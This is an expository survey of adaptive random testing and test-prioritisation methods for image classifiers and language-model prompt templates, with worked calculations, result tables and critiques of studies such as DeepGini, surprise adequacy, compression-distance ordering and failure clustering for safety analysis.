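Suppose 10% of pictures are unusual, and a network fails on 12% of them and on 2% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 3%, so random testing needs 33 tests on average to find a failure. Among ten random candidates, at least one is unusual 65% of the time. A tester who runs an unusual candidate whenever there is one, without using any information from earlier passes, finds a failure on 8.5% of tests. This tester needs about 12 tests on average, 65% fewer than random testing.

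The max-min rule does tend to favour unusual pictures, for the same reason that it favours the edges of a numerical domain.

Research on *surprise adequacy* provides evidence that networks fail more on unusual pictures. Surprise adequacy is a family of scores, introduced by Kim, Feldt and Yoo in 2019, that compare a network's internal numbers for a new input with those for the training data. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) ranked test pictures by several such scores. One measures how far a picture lies from the training pictures of its predicted class, allowing for how much that class normally varies.

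On MNIST, the average misclassified picture was about 10% of the way down this list, compared with 50% for a random order. At least half of the misclassified pictures must be in the top 20%, since otherwise their average position would be lower down. The failure rate there is therefore about 2.5 times the overall rate. A tester who drew at random from the top 20% would need at least 59% fewer tests, even without spreading them out.

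So a preference for unusual pictures could by itself produce a saving about as large as ARTDL's. But on CIFAR-10, the same ranking put the average misclassified picture 44% of the way down, which is not much better than chance. The explanation is also an inference, because these scores used the tested network's activations and its training data, whereas ARTDL uses VGG-16 and the earlier tests. Comparing ARTDL with a rule that picks the candidate farthest from the training pictures and ignores earlier tests could settle the question. If both did equally well, spreading the tests would have contributed nothing.

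Transformed images could produce the same effect. In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) trained a network that classified 99.26% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly. Its accuracy on transformed test digits was 96.23% with rotation set to 30 degrees, 74.99% at 60 and 57.04% at 90.

If a tester draws equally from the ordinary digits and these three rotated sets, the overall failure rate is 18% and random testing needs an average of 5.5 tests to find a failure. If stronger rotation makes a digit look more unusual, a rule that always runs the most unusual of ten candidates will pick the most strongly rotated one. This rule needs about 2.4 tests, or 57% fewer, but the failures it finds show only that heavily rotated digits are hard to classify.

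### Cheaper distances

Extracting features with VGG-16 can take far longer than running a test, because VGG-16 performs about 15 billion multiplications on a picture of its standard size, whereas a small digit classifier needs fewer than a million. By the earlier break-even argument, with ten new candidates per test and a saving of 62.74%, ART saves time only if a test takes more than about six times as long as extracting the features of one picture. A test easily meets this condition if a person has to label the picture, but not if it only involves running a small network on a picture with a known label.

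*A lightweight adaptive random testing method for deep learning systems* (Mao, Song and Chen, 2023) introduced a faster version, Lw-ARTDL. Lw-ARTDL divides the test suite into groups with *k-means*, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. It then compares each candidate only with tests in the same group. If the pictures divided evenly into ten groups, choosing 1,000 tests from ten candidates each would take about 500,000 distance calculations instead of 5 million.

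On two deep learning systems, Lw-ARTDL found failures in much less time than ARTDL and was also better at finding them under most of the distance measures tried. This is odd if ARTDL's advantage comes from careful spacing, because Lw-ARTDL ignores nearby tests that fall in a different group. It may do better because a candidate in a group with few tests is usually far from all of them, so the method keeps choosing tests from such groups.

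Yi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Random Testing of Deep Learning Systems Using Image Hashing*, replaced the VGG-16 features with image hashes. An *image hash* is a short string of ones and zeros that changes little or not at all when the picture changes slightly. In a common form of *perceptual hashing*, a program shrinks the picture, converts it to grey, breaks it into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps 64 of the coarsest. Each pattern becomes a 1 if it is stronger than the median and a 0 otherwise.

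Comparing two hashes takes very little computation, because the distance can be the number of positions at which they differ. A 64-bit hash is also about 2,000 times smaller than 4,096 features stored at 32 bits each.

Perceptual hashing worked best of the three types of image hashing that Yi and colleagues studied. Compared with existing approaches, their method was very good at finding failures on most datasets and models, and it was significantly more efficient. A perceptual hash records the layout of light and dark and contains no information about what a bus looks like. Its success suggests that VGG-16's ability to recognise objects may contribute little to the saving. The result would fit a preference for odd-looking pictures, although spreading tests over different layouts could also explain it.

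### Known labels and unreadable pictures

Experiments that choose tests from a fixed, labelled collection have a practical weakness, because the labels already exist and the tester could run every picture. In the experiments by Weiss and Tonella, a network classified an entire MNIST test set in less than two seconds, so running fewer tests there saves almost no time.

Such experiments are useful for estimating how many labels the method would save when the pictures are unlabeled and a person must label each one selected. However, the method can't find failures on kinds of pictures that are missing from the collection, such as buses at night.

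When the failure rate is high, a large percentage saving can also amount to only a few tests. The CIFAR-10 networks in the same study classified only about 69% of the pictures correctly, so random testing would need about three tests to find a misprediction, and a saving of 63% would spare the tester about two.

Generating new pictures avoids the limits of a fixed collection, but the labels carried over from the original pictures may be wrong. When Ahuja and colleagues set the shift to half the picture's width and height, which can push much of a digit out of the frame, accuracy fell to 17%. Even a network trained on digits shifted in the same way classified only 86.82% of them correctly, compared with 98.24% when the shift was a quarter, so many of the pictures were probably unreadable. A tester who keeps the original labels counts errors on these pictures as failures.

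ART may make the problem worse, because a ruined picture is likely to be far from every earlier test. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) criticises many studies for generating failures without adequately checking picture quality, and adds that simple distance-based scores often don't match human perception. A method that selects pictures by distance therefore needs a separate check that a person could still recognise what each one shows.

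### Using the network's own confidence

The output of a conventional program usually doesn't show how close it came to being different. But an image classifier normally assigns a probability to every class and returns the class with the highest. These probabilities are often inaccurate, but they can still show which answers are most likely to be wrong.

*DeepGini*, introduced by Feng and colleagues in 2020, ranks pictures by

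1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the class probabilities. If a network assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 0.04. If it assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0.58, so the tester labels that picture sooner. A simpler score is 1 minus the highest probability, which gives 0.02 and 0.5. With only two classes, both scores always produce the same order, because each rises as the probabilities approach one half.

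Weiss and Tonella compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings, training 100 networks for each dataset to keep a single unusual network from skewing the result. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and IMDB film reviews. The table shows the *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD), which is roughly 100% minus the average position of a misclassified input, measured as a percentage of the list's length. A random order scores 50%.

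| Ranking | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.22% | 86.35% | 70.89% | 73.52% | 1 s |
| 1 minus highest probability | 98.22% | 86.42% | 70.81% | 73.52% | 1 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.48% | 76.71% | 61.17% | 66.20% | 1,060 s |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 87.47% | 60.99% | 49.77% | 55.83% | 152 s |
| A version of neuron coverage | 56.89% | 42.91% | 49.59% | 60.08% | 53 s |

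Distance-based surprise divides the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. Likelihood-based surprise estimates how rare the network's activations are for the input. *Neuron coverage* is modelled on code coverage and favours inputs that activate parts of the network in new ways.

The low scores on CIFAR-10 are partly due to the networks' poor accuracy. Almost a third of the pictures are misclassified and they can't all come first, so even a perfect ranking would score only about 85%.

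Selecting tests by confidence clearly worked better than selecting them by distance on the ordinary test sets. DeepGini's result on MNIST means, by the argument used earlier for unusual pictures, that at least half of the misclassified digits were in the top 3.6% of the list. Drawing at random from that part would save at least 93% of the tests. This is far more than ARTDL's 62.74%, although the two figures come from different networks and ways of producing tests.

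The advantage depends on the inputs. On Fashion-MNIST pictures corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage, DeepGini scored 72.36% and distance-based surprise 71.48%. Weiss and Tonella criticised the original DeepGini study for testing on adversarial examples. An attack usually stops as soon as the wrong class wins, which leaves the network almost undecided, so a confidence score easily detects the picture. DeepGini scored over 98% on adversarial MNIST digits but 87.80% on corrupted ones.

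Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, likewise object that researchers had evaluated promising selection methods only in simple scenarios. The most worrying scenario for a confidence score is a network that gives wrong answers with high confidence. If a network has learned to identify cows by the grass, it may label a horse on grass as a cow with high confidence, and DeepGini would then put that picture near the bottom of the list.

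### Ranking transformed pictures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that testers of classifiers should stop pursuing diversity. Because testers know they are looking for misclassifications, they should choose the inputs most likely to cause them. The paper's *margin score* is the network's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right class.

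They compared it with three methods based on diversity. The first was *adaptive test selection*, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2022 for choosing a small subset of a large collection. It looks for pictures with uncertain predictions and varied patterns of class scores. The second measured how much a transformation changed the network's internal numbers, and the third used neuron coverage.

In each round, every method chose among altered versions of a picture, and the next round started from the chosen version. One network classified 67.73% of the original CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. After one round of transformations such as rotation, zoom and blur, its accuracy fell to 3.10% on the pictures chosen by margin and 4.77% on those chosen by the best version of the internal-change measure. After three rounds, it had fallen to 0.05% and 0.33%, respectively.

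The margin score has a built-in advantage here. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the candidate, so choosing the candidate with the highest score finds a failure in any round that contains one. To calculate the scores, the tester has to run the network on every candidate and know the right labels, which already tests them all and leaves no need to select one. The result is a good argument against elaborate selection when labels are inherited and the network is fast, but it gives little help in deciding which pictures a person should label.

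The comparison with very small distortions is more informative. In it, Wang and colleagues used gradients to estimate the margin without running each altered picture, and after three rounds this method was almost ten times as effective as the diversity measures. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a step along the gradient reached a nearby flat boundary but random noise almost never did.

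Wang and colleagues also measured how well the diversity rankings agreed with rankings by the network's *loss*, a measure of its error on the correct label. On their scale, identical orders score 1 and random orders about 0.52. On two datasets, the agreement was only 0.54 to 0.58 for small distortions, but 0.71 to 0.79 for the larger, natural transformations. Diversity may therefore have worked mainly by indicating how strongly a transformation had altered the picture. These results do not test ARTDL directly, because the internal-change measure compares a picture with its own original, whereas ARTDL compares it with earlier tests.

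### Finding different kinds of failure

Ranking inputs by confidence can put many examples of the same confusion near the top of the list. If a network is unsure about hundreds of 4s that look like 9s, those digits may come first, and the tester will label many of them before finding a different confusion. A tester who already expects hundreds of mispredictions might prefer ten different confusions to a hundred examples of one.

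Gao and colleagues defined a *fault type* as a pair made up of the correct label and the wrong label the network assigned. A 7 classified as a 1 has the type 7 → 1, and a ten-class problem has 90 possible types. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) used this definition to compare selection methods on adversarial versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Two surprise-based methods, one using distance and the other an estimate of how common an input is, found the widest variety of fault types. The paper's own method came third. So distance can be useful even where it finds fewer failures in total.

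Variety among the selected pictures may matter most for retraining. Weiss and Tonella compared adding selected pictures to the training data with adding random ones. On corrupted Fashion-MNIST pictures, selecting by distance-based surprise improved accuracy by 1.41 percentage points more than random selection, and selecting by DeepGini by 1.30 points more. Across all the datasets, they found no significant difference in retraining gains between the distance-based score and the simple confidence scores, although the confidence scores had been much better at finding misclassifications. All the gains were small, so the choice of pictures mattered less for retraining than for finding failures.

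Counting pairs of labels is a crude way to measure variety because one pair can have several causes. A network may confuse cows with horses because of the background in some pictures and the pose in others. Wang and colleagues accept another use of diversity that labels alone don't capture. For example, tests that all come from one group of people can't show that the network performs worse on another group. To check for this, the tester has to decide in advance which groups matter, much as with the categories used for non-numerical inputs.

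Several methods now combine the two aims. *DeepGD* (2023) selects pictures that the classifier is uncertain about and that differ from one another, and its selections were consistently more diverse than those of the methods it was compared with. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) does something similar for reinforcement-learning agents by combining varied test environments with a quick estimate of how likely each is to cause a failure. This seems more promising than spreading tests out alone, because the tester keeps the information about likely failures and uses distance only to avoid repetition.

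More recent evaluations also measure variety. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures the number of failures, the number of different wrong labels a generator produces from one starting picture, and the share of starting pictures that lead to any failure. A separate score uses features from DINOv2, a newer image network, to measure how far each generated picture has drifted from its original, so a generator that finds thousands of failures by ruining pictures should score badly.

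Testing methods can rank differently on the number of failures they find and the diversity of their tests. In their 2026 experiments on reinforcement-learning agents, Lin and colleagues had each method generate 10,000 tests and repeated every experiment 20 times. Their own method spread its tests more evenly than random testing in every environment. Another method, QD, had low diversity but found many failures, because after each failure it concentrated on altering the input that had caused it.

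## Adaptive random testing of language-model prompts

Many applications send a language model the same instructions every time and change only a few details. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a program that answers invitations uses a fixed *prompt template* with slots for the invitation, whether the user will attend, and a personal message. They test the template and treat the contents of the slots as its input.

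The model may take seconds to answer, and a person often has to grade the result, so the time spent calculating distances is rarely an obstacle. Finding a suitable way to measure the distance between texts is harder.

### Ordering a pool of inputs

Random strings would almost never form a sensible invitation, so Yoon and colleagues start with a pool of realistic inputs, which may come from users or a generator. In each round, the tester samples some candidates from the pool and runs the one that FSCS would choose. The tester then removes that input from the pool and returns the other candidates. Testing continues after a failure, and the tester can order all the inputs by continuing until the pool is empty.

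They tried three distances. *Normalised compression distance* (NCD) uses an ordinary file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is x followed by y, then

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Compressors save space by storing repeated passages only once, so two similar texts compressed together take up little more space than one of them alone. If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together, their distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. If they had nothing in common, they might compress to 220 bytes together, which would give a distance of 1.

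The *2-gram cosine distance* compares the texts' q-gram counts, with q = 2 and either characters or words as the symbols. If a and b are the two lists of counts, the distance is

1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|).

With character pairs, "aba" and "abb" share one of their two pairs, so their distance is 0.5.

The third distance applies the same formula to features from *Sentence-BERT*, a network that produces similar features for sentences with similar meanings. It can be small for a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, where the other two distances would probably be large.

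### Results on 46 templates

Yoon and colleagues tested 26 prompt templates from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, on GPT-4o-mini, and 20 templates from a public collection of prompts on GPT-4o. Each template in the first group had a pool of up to 100 inputs, and each in the second had up to 1,000. Every input had a known answer and the templates required a fixed answer format, so a program could grade the outputs.

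They scored each order by its *average percentage of failures detected*, the same APFD used earlier for ranking pictures. If m of n inputs fail, and they come at positions T₁ to Tₘ, then

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + Tₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n).

With 20 failures among 100 inputs, the score is 90% if all the failures come first and 10% if they all come last.

According to the published scores, compression distance improved APFD by about 3.6 percentage points on average and by at most 34.3 points, from 48.3 to 82.6, on a task about following directions. These gains are reported as 7.24% and 34.3%, but the first is a relative gain and the second is in percentage points. The other two distances gave no statistically significant improvement over random order.

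Compression distance also gave uneven gains across templates. It beat random order on 29 and did worse on 17, with a median gain of just over 1 point. Five templates account for about two-thirds of the net gain. The table shows how much the choice of distance mattered on six tasks.

| Task | Compression | 2-gram | Sentence-BERT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 82.6 | 67.3 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
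| Balancing brackets | 71.3 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Counting objects | 60.3 | 51.7 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | 40.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 48.6 |
| Classifying encyclopedia entries | 51.9 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 45.9 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 52.2 |

Yoon and colleagues suggest that compression distance did well on tasks whose inputs are hard to represent by meaning, such as strings of brackets. They propose predicting the best distance from the task and its inputs, but did not test a way to do so. A poorly chosen distance may give worse results than using none.

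They also tried *test set diameter*, which extends compression distance from pairs of inputs to whole sets. It scored 80.8 on counting objects, and its average gain of 7.0% was close to that of compression distance. But selecting half of a pool of 1,000 took 1,648 seconds, compared with 67 for the version that compares pairs.

### Why a distance can do worse than chance

On counting objects, the average failure came about three-quarters of the way through the Sentence-BERT order. The reverse order would have scored 73.9. The distance was therefore highly informative about where the failures were, but the max-min rule chose inputs in the wrong order. The failing inputs were probably close to many others in the feature space, and the rule leaves such inputs until last.

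This could happen because two lists of fruit have nearly the same meaning even when one is much harder to count. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProbeLLM* that when failures are grouped, features taken from the prompt alone tend to group them by topic and mix different kinds of error, so they add a description of what went wrong. A tester choosing the next input can't use such a description, because the model hasn't answered that input yet.

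APFD also measures something different from what ART was designed to improve. The usual version of ART orders tests by their distance from every earlier test, so the order doesn't depend on which tests pass. If the failures were equally likely to be anywhere in the pool, any such order would have an APFD of 50% on average, even if the failures formed a single tight cluster. Spreading tests can't improve the E-measure under that assumption for the same reason.

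A consistent gain or loss must therefore come from the kinds of input the distance rule tends to select. Spreading the tests out might still have found the first failure sooner, but Yoon and colleagues did not report the F-measure.

Compression distance may favour long inputs, because compressors usually add a fixed number of bytes to every file. If this overhead is 20 bytes, two unrelated texts that each need another 30 bytes have a distance of 30/50, or 0.60, while two that each need another 300 bytes have a distance of 300/320, or 0.94. A long input therefore tends to have a large distance from every other input, so the tester runs it early.

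Long lists of objects or directions are plausibly harder for a model, which would explain some of the gain without any clustering. A comparison with an order that runs the longest inputs first would help settle this.

### Measuring distance only from passes

Yoon and colleagues then changed which earlier tests the method uses to choose the next one. In conventional software, a second failure near the first often has the same cause, so the tester may want to avoid it. But someone revising a prompt may want several similar failures, because they reveal a pattern and so suggest a clearer instruction than a single failure would. In one classification task, GPT-4o mistook descriptions of companies for descriptions of buildings when the text mentioned locations.

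Their modified method measures distance only from tests that passed. A failure no longer pushes later tests away, so the search can stay nearby.

Suppose a pool of 100 contains 40 nearly identical inputs, all of which fail, and 60 very different ones, all of which pass. The first test passes, and the second is one of the 40. If the tester compares all the remaining inputs each time, the usual rule runs the other 59 passing inputs before the remaining 39 failing ones, and APFD is 21%. The modified rule runs those 39 immediately, and APFD is 79%. Both rules find the first failure on the second test.

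The actual gain was much smaller. With compression distance, the modified rule improved APFD by 0.96% on average and 9.32% at most, with gains on 32 of the 46 templates. It also gave small, statistically significant improvements with the other distances.

This suggests that few of these templates had failures in tight groups well away from the passes, at least by these distance measures. If passing inputs lie among the failing ones, the modified rule still steers the search away from both. But the rule is a weak test of clustering, because it stops avoiding failures but doesn't look for more inputs like them.

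### Spreading tests and judging difficulty

A larger study, *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026), found even less benefit from spreading tests out. It covered ten benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as repairing software. Each benchmark had published results for 12 to 101 agents. The adaptive random method converted each task description into features, reduced these to ten dimensions, and repeatedly chose the task farthest from those already selected.

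The table gives, for three of the benchmarks, the median number of failures found by running a fifth of the tasks. For the last row, another language model rated several aspects of each task's difficulty in advance, and the tester ran the hardest tasks first.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 88.6 | 30.3 |
| Adaptive random | 27.4 | 87.3 | 31.7 |
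| Longest description first | 34.0 | 106.5 | 41.0 |
| Rated hardest first | 53.0 | 109.0 | 44.0 |

Adaptive random selection found about as many failures as random selection, as the E-measure argument predicts when the distance rule doesn't favour difficult inputs. Another method, which spread tasks out by wording and gave rare words more weight, found fewer failures than random selection on nine of the ten benchmarks. Across all ten, running the longest tasks first was significantly better than random selection. This makes it more plausible that length contributed to the compression-distance results, although the tasks and models were different.

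Spreading out the selected tasks was more useful for estimating an agent's overall success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the median error was 2.1 percentage points with adaptive random selection and 3.3 with random selection. Selecting the tasks rated hardest gave an error of 25.8 points, because those tasks don't represent the whole benchmark.

Spreading out test inputs can also help to build a model of which inputs are difficult. *Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) selects inputs for people to label, half by applying ART's max-min rule to a language model's activations and half by choosing those where Clotho's statistical model of passing inputs is least certain. It then ranks the remaining inputs by how much they differ from the passing ones.

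When inputs were ranked by scores learned from small open models, an average of 42.5 of the top 100 failed on three commercial models, compared with 18.7 of 100 random inputs. Here the max-min rule helps gather the evidence, but the tester finds the failures by looking for inputs unlike any known to pass.

Distance can also add variety to a search for failures. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared several search methods on applications including an in-car assistant for finding restaurants and other places. An ordinary search kept altering the requests that produced the worst answers. A diversified version also rewarded requests that were far from failures already found.

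Averaged over three models, the ordinary search found 136 failures in two hours, the diversified search 91 and random testing 50. The researchers grouped all the failures by similarity and compared equal-sized samples from each method. The diversified search covered 86% of the groups, random testing 82% and the ordinary search 75%. The diversified search therefore kept much of the ordinary search's advantage over random testing in the number of failures found, without losing random testing's variety.

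### Failures that share one slot value

Some prompt failures form clear regions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, created about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. One problem is to find how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls, and the fraction of the golf balls that are blue. About 82% of the failures of one small model, gpt-oss-20b, on this problem occurred when the fraction of blue golf balls was 2/7. With 168 balls, half of them golf balls, it answered 12 instead of 24.

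This resembles a strip pattern because the failures extend across many values of the other slots. A general text distance would probably change little if 2/7 became 3/7, but much more if the name and the kind of ball changed. A tester who tried every value of every slot would reach 2/7 much more reliably.

Kim and colleagues highlight two other model-problem pairs in which a single value accounted for most of the failures, 81% in one and 86% in the other. Failures were less concentrated in some other pairs, particularly those where failures were common.

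They used these patterns to estimate failure rates. Their method starts with random prompts, then draws slot values more often if they have appeared in failures, and corrects the final estimate for this bias. For one model-problem pair, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The reduction was less than 20-fold for every other pair, and a few pairs needed almost as many runs as with uniform sampling.

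### Passing as a matter of degree

Kim and colleagues counted an input as a failure only if a majority vote over several answers was wrong. As they increased the number of votes, the failures became more concentrated in particular slot values. Voting removes many occasional errors, which can happen on almost any input, and leaves the inputs that a model repeatedly gets wrong.

Even a majority vote can classify the same prompt differently each time it is repeated. If a model answers a prompt correctly 60% of the time, a vote over five runs will be wrong about 32% of the time. In the data that Asgari and colleagues used for Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, about a third of agent-task pairs had both successes and failures. The probability of failure therefore changes gradually at the edge of a failure region, and a pass near the edge is weak evidence about the next run.

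The problem is worse when a single failure matters, as with unsafe answers. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer in 2% of runs has a 90% chance of passing five runs in a row, but a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In those runs, 4,923 of the prompts never failed, but 790 of these failed at least once in a separate test of 150 runs each. The overall share of unsafe answers was about 7.5% in both tests.

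They then ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs by how similar in meaning they were to known failures. For Qwen, the top tenth contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth, and for Gemma 3n E4B, another small model, 1.7 times as many. Failures on these prompts therefore cluster by meaning to some extent, and a tester can find more of them by searching near known failures. But even in Qwen's top tenth, more than 60% of the prompts produced no failure in 150 runs.

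## Clustering the failures a network has already shown

ART looks for new failures by assuming that failures cluster, so it needs a pass to be evidence that nearby inputs will also pass. Developers of neural networks also cluster failures they have already found, to work out what caused them. This instead requires failures with the same cause to resemble one another, which can be true even if passing inputs lie among them.

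A network has no faulty line of code to correct, so a developer can't count its faults by fixing them one at a time and seeing which failures disappear. One network that Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested misclassified 1,707 of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, but many of these failures probably share a cause.

### From mispredictions to clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults in a network by grouping its mispredictions. They collect every picture that the network misclassifies in its training and test sets and use VGG-16 to turn each one into 512 features. They then add two more features, the correct label and the wrong label that the network assigned.

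Since clustering works poorly with so many dimensions, they reduce the 514 numbers to a much shorter list with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then apply HDBSCAN, which treats crowded areas as clusters and isolated points as noise.

An older and simpler algorithm, DBSCAN, shows how this works. Suppose eight failures lie on a line at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 5.0, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2. The developer counts a point as crowded if at least three points, including itself, lie within 0.15 of it. The crowded points are 1.1, 1.2 and 8.1. Joining them to their neighbours produces one cluster from 1.0 to 1.3 and another from 8.0 to 8.2, and leaves 5.0 as noise. A distance of 5 would put all eight points in one cluster, and a distance of 0.05 would produce no clusters. HDBSCAN avoids fixing a single distance by keeping the clusters that persist over a range of distances,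 but it has other settings, such as the minimum size of a cluster.

Each cluster then counts as one fault:

| Pictures | Network | Mispredictions, training set | Mispredictions, test set | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 1,173 | 1,707 | 187 |
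| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 177 |
| House numbers | LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 147 |

The researchers excluded between 56 and 213 of each network's test mispredictions, which the algorithm treated as noise. They acknowledge that their count therefore misses faults that cause too few mispredictions to form a cluster. Excluding these is reasonable for comparing test methods, but a rare failure can matter a great deal in a safety-critical system.

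They tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network. To choose among them, they inspected plots of the features and used two scores, one of which was the *Silhouette score*. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

(b − a)/max(a, b),

so a point with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. The final clusters averaged between 0.64 and 0.75, which is high. But choosing the best of 500 attempts raises the score, and a high score shows only that the clusters are compact and well separated, not that each has its own cause.

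The two label features are also a problem. Each label takes up one feature, so it is presumably encoded as its class number. This encoding would place class 3 closer to class 4 than to class 8, although a handwritten 3 looks more like an 8.

### Diversity and the number of clusters found

Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted a count of faults so that they could test whether more diverse test sets find more of them. Their main measure is *geometric diversity*. If V is a table with one row of features for each picture in a set S, then

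G(S) = det(V·Vᵀ),

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and det is the determinant. The result is the squared volume of the box, usually a slanted one, whose edges are the rows of V.

With two pictures and two features each, the box is a parallelogram. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a square, and G is 1. The rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) point in more similar directions, and G falls to 0.36. G is 0 for two identical pictures and for any set with more pictures than features. G also depends on the size of the features. Changing (1, 0) to (2, 0) in the first example raises G from 1 to 4, although the angle between the rows stays the same.

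The researchers first checked whether each diversity measure rises when a set of 100 pictures covers more classes. Geometric diversity rose steadily from one class to ten. Normalised compression distance, which did best on the prompt templates in the previous section, failed this check because its average scores all lay between 0.9895 and 0.9913. It also took about an hour to score each set.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures, for each of the six combinations of network and dataset. In each of these 30 settings, they calculated the rank correlation between a set's diversity or coverage and the number of fault clusters it reached. They report a positive, statistically significant correlation for geometric diversity in all 30 settings, for basic neuron coverage in only 2, and for the best of the seven coverage measures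 in 5.

The correlations for geometric diversity were modest. In four of the six combinations they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, so diversity accounted for about 6% to 15% of the variation in the sets' ranks. The experiment also compared random sets that happened to differ in diversity, so it didn't test how many faults a tester would find by deliberately choosing a diverse set.

These correlations are also surprisingly consistent. With 60 sets per setting, sampling error alone should give them a standard deviation of about 0.12, but across the 20 settings in those four combinations it is less than 0.04. For neuron coverage, the correlations in the same settings range from −0.22 to 0.29, which is closer to the expected spread. If the true correlation for geometric diversity is about 0.3, it should reach significance in roughly two-thirds of the settings, but it does so in all of them. Someone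 should repeat the experiment with new sets before testers rely on the result.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers had found no significant correlation between diversity and the number of mispredictions. This is as expected from the earlier argument about the E-measure, since spreading tests out doesn't raise the average number of failures. The researchers suspected instead that repeated failures with the same cause had hidden the benefit of diversity.

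That explanation doesn't work well for small sets. The 12-layer network mispredicts about 17 of 100 random CIFAR-10 test pictures. If its 187 clusters were equally large, these 17 would fall into about 16 clusters, so counting faults would give almost the same result as counting mispredictions. Unequal clusters would produce more repeats, but it is still odd that diversity correlated with only one of the counts.

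### Clusters for safety engineers

Automotive safety standards require engineers to identify the situations in which a system might be unsafe. According to *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), clustering failures helps them do this because each cluster represents a situation whose likelihood and consequences an engineer can assess.

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, a method that groups failures by how the tested network reached its wrong answer. For each failing picture, HUDD works backwards from the output to calculate how much each neuron contributed. It records these numbers in tables called heatmaps, one for each layer.

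HUDD then measures the Euclidean distance between every pair of heatmaps from the same layer. Each picture starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. HUDD settles on the number of clusters beyond which splitting them further would make them only slightly more compact. It keeps the result from the layer with the most compact clusters.

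Fahmy and colleagues worked with IEE, a company that makes sensors for monitoring people in cars. One of their networks classifies the direction of a driver's gaze. In one cluster of failures, the eyes looked straight ahead, which was not among the network's eight classes. The developer has to add the missing class, because retraining alone would not fix this.

For three networks, they could compare the clusters with likely causes, because a simulator had produced the pictures and recorded details such as gaze angle. They listed values expected to cause failures, such as the angles at which the correct label changes. A cluster matched a cause if the relevant quantity varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all failures, and its average within the cluster was close to a listed value. This was true of 13 of 15 clusters for gaze direction, 8 of 14 for closed eyes and 15 of 17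 for head position.

These results are encouraging, but some matches could be coincidental. The eight listed gaze angles are 45 degrees apart, and a cluster's average angle counted as close if it was within 11.25 degrees of one of them, so half of all possible angles would count. A cluster could also match through another quantity, such as how far the eye was open. Clusters made from randomly chosen failures would have shown how many matches to expect by chance. The test can also miss plausible causes. For example, both unmatched head-position clusters showed people with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training pictures.

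Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, replaced the heatmaps with VGG-16 features. Their method, SAFE, reduces the 512 features to 256 and groups the pictures with DBSCAN, so it doesn't need access to the inside of the tested network. They trained each of the three networks ten times and report medians for SAFE:

| Network | Clusters matching a listed cause, HUDD | Clusters matching, SAFE | Listed causes found, HUDD | Listed causes found, SAFE |
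|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 86% | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Closed eyes | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head position | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

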